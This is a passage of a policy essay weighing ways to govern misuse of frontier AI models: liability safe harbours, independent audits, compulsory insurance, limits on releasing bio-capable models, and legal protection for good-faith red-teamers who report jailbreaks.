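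A safe harbour would protect developers who meet an agreed standard from some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would limit this protection to tort claims over misuse by users. Companies would still be liable for breaking statutes and for harm from their own internal use of a model. Companies could be persuaded to join a voluntary safety scheme to gain this certainty, but the standard might become outdated while it still protected them. Under a weaker version, which the paper also considers, courts would only presume that the developer took reasonable care. This seems better, because the patient could still win by showing that the developer had ignored a public jailbreak for three weeks.

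Audits could uncover problems before anyone gets hurt, and Ramakrishnan thinks government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows what such a review can add. But an auditor who depends on a developer for future business may be reluctant to fail that developer. Auditors would need independent funding and the freedom to design their own attacks instead of running a fixed test.

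Compulsory insurance would ensure that there was money to compensate victims. It could also reward good safeguards with lower premiums. If better filters cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer's expected cost would fall by $5 million a year, and it could pass on some of the saving. This works for frequent crimes such as fraud, where insurers can learn from past claims. But the risk of a pandemic is too uncertain to price, and no insurer could cover the full loss.

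Limits on release suit those cases because they prevent harm that money can't repair. A government could, for example, forbid the general release of a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons until its safeguards pass an independent test. Honest researchers would lose access, however, and developers in countries without such limits may release similar models anyway. Someone other than the developer should measure the model's capability, because a limit based on the developer's own tests would give it a reason to test less thoroughly.

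Legal protection for red-teamers is the cheapest of these policies. Red-teamers who break a safeguard without permission may lose their accounts or be sued for violating the terms of service. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A law could protect researchers who test only their own accounts, avoid other people's data, promptly report what they find and keep dangerous details confidential.

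Criminals might claim to be researchers, but these conditions would make the claim hard to sustain for anyone who sold a jailbreak or used one to attack a hospital. A company that received a researcher's report could no longer say it didn't know about the jailbreak. Ignoring the report would then be risky in court, which would give companies that now discourage such reports a reason to answer them.
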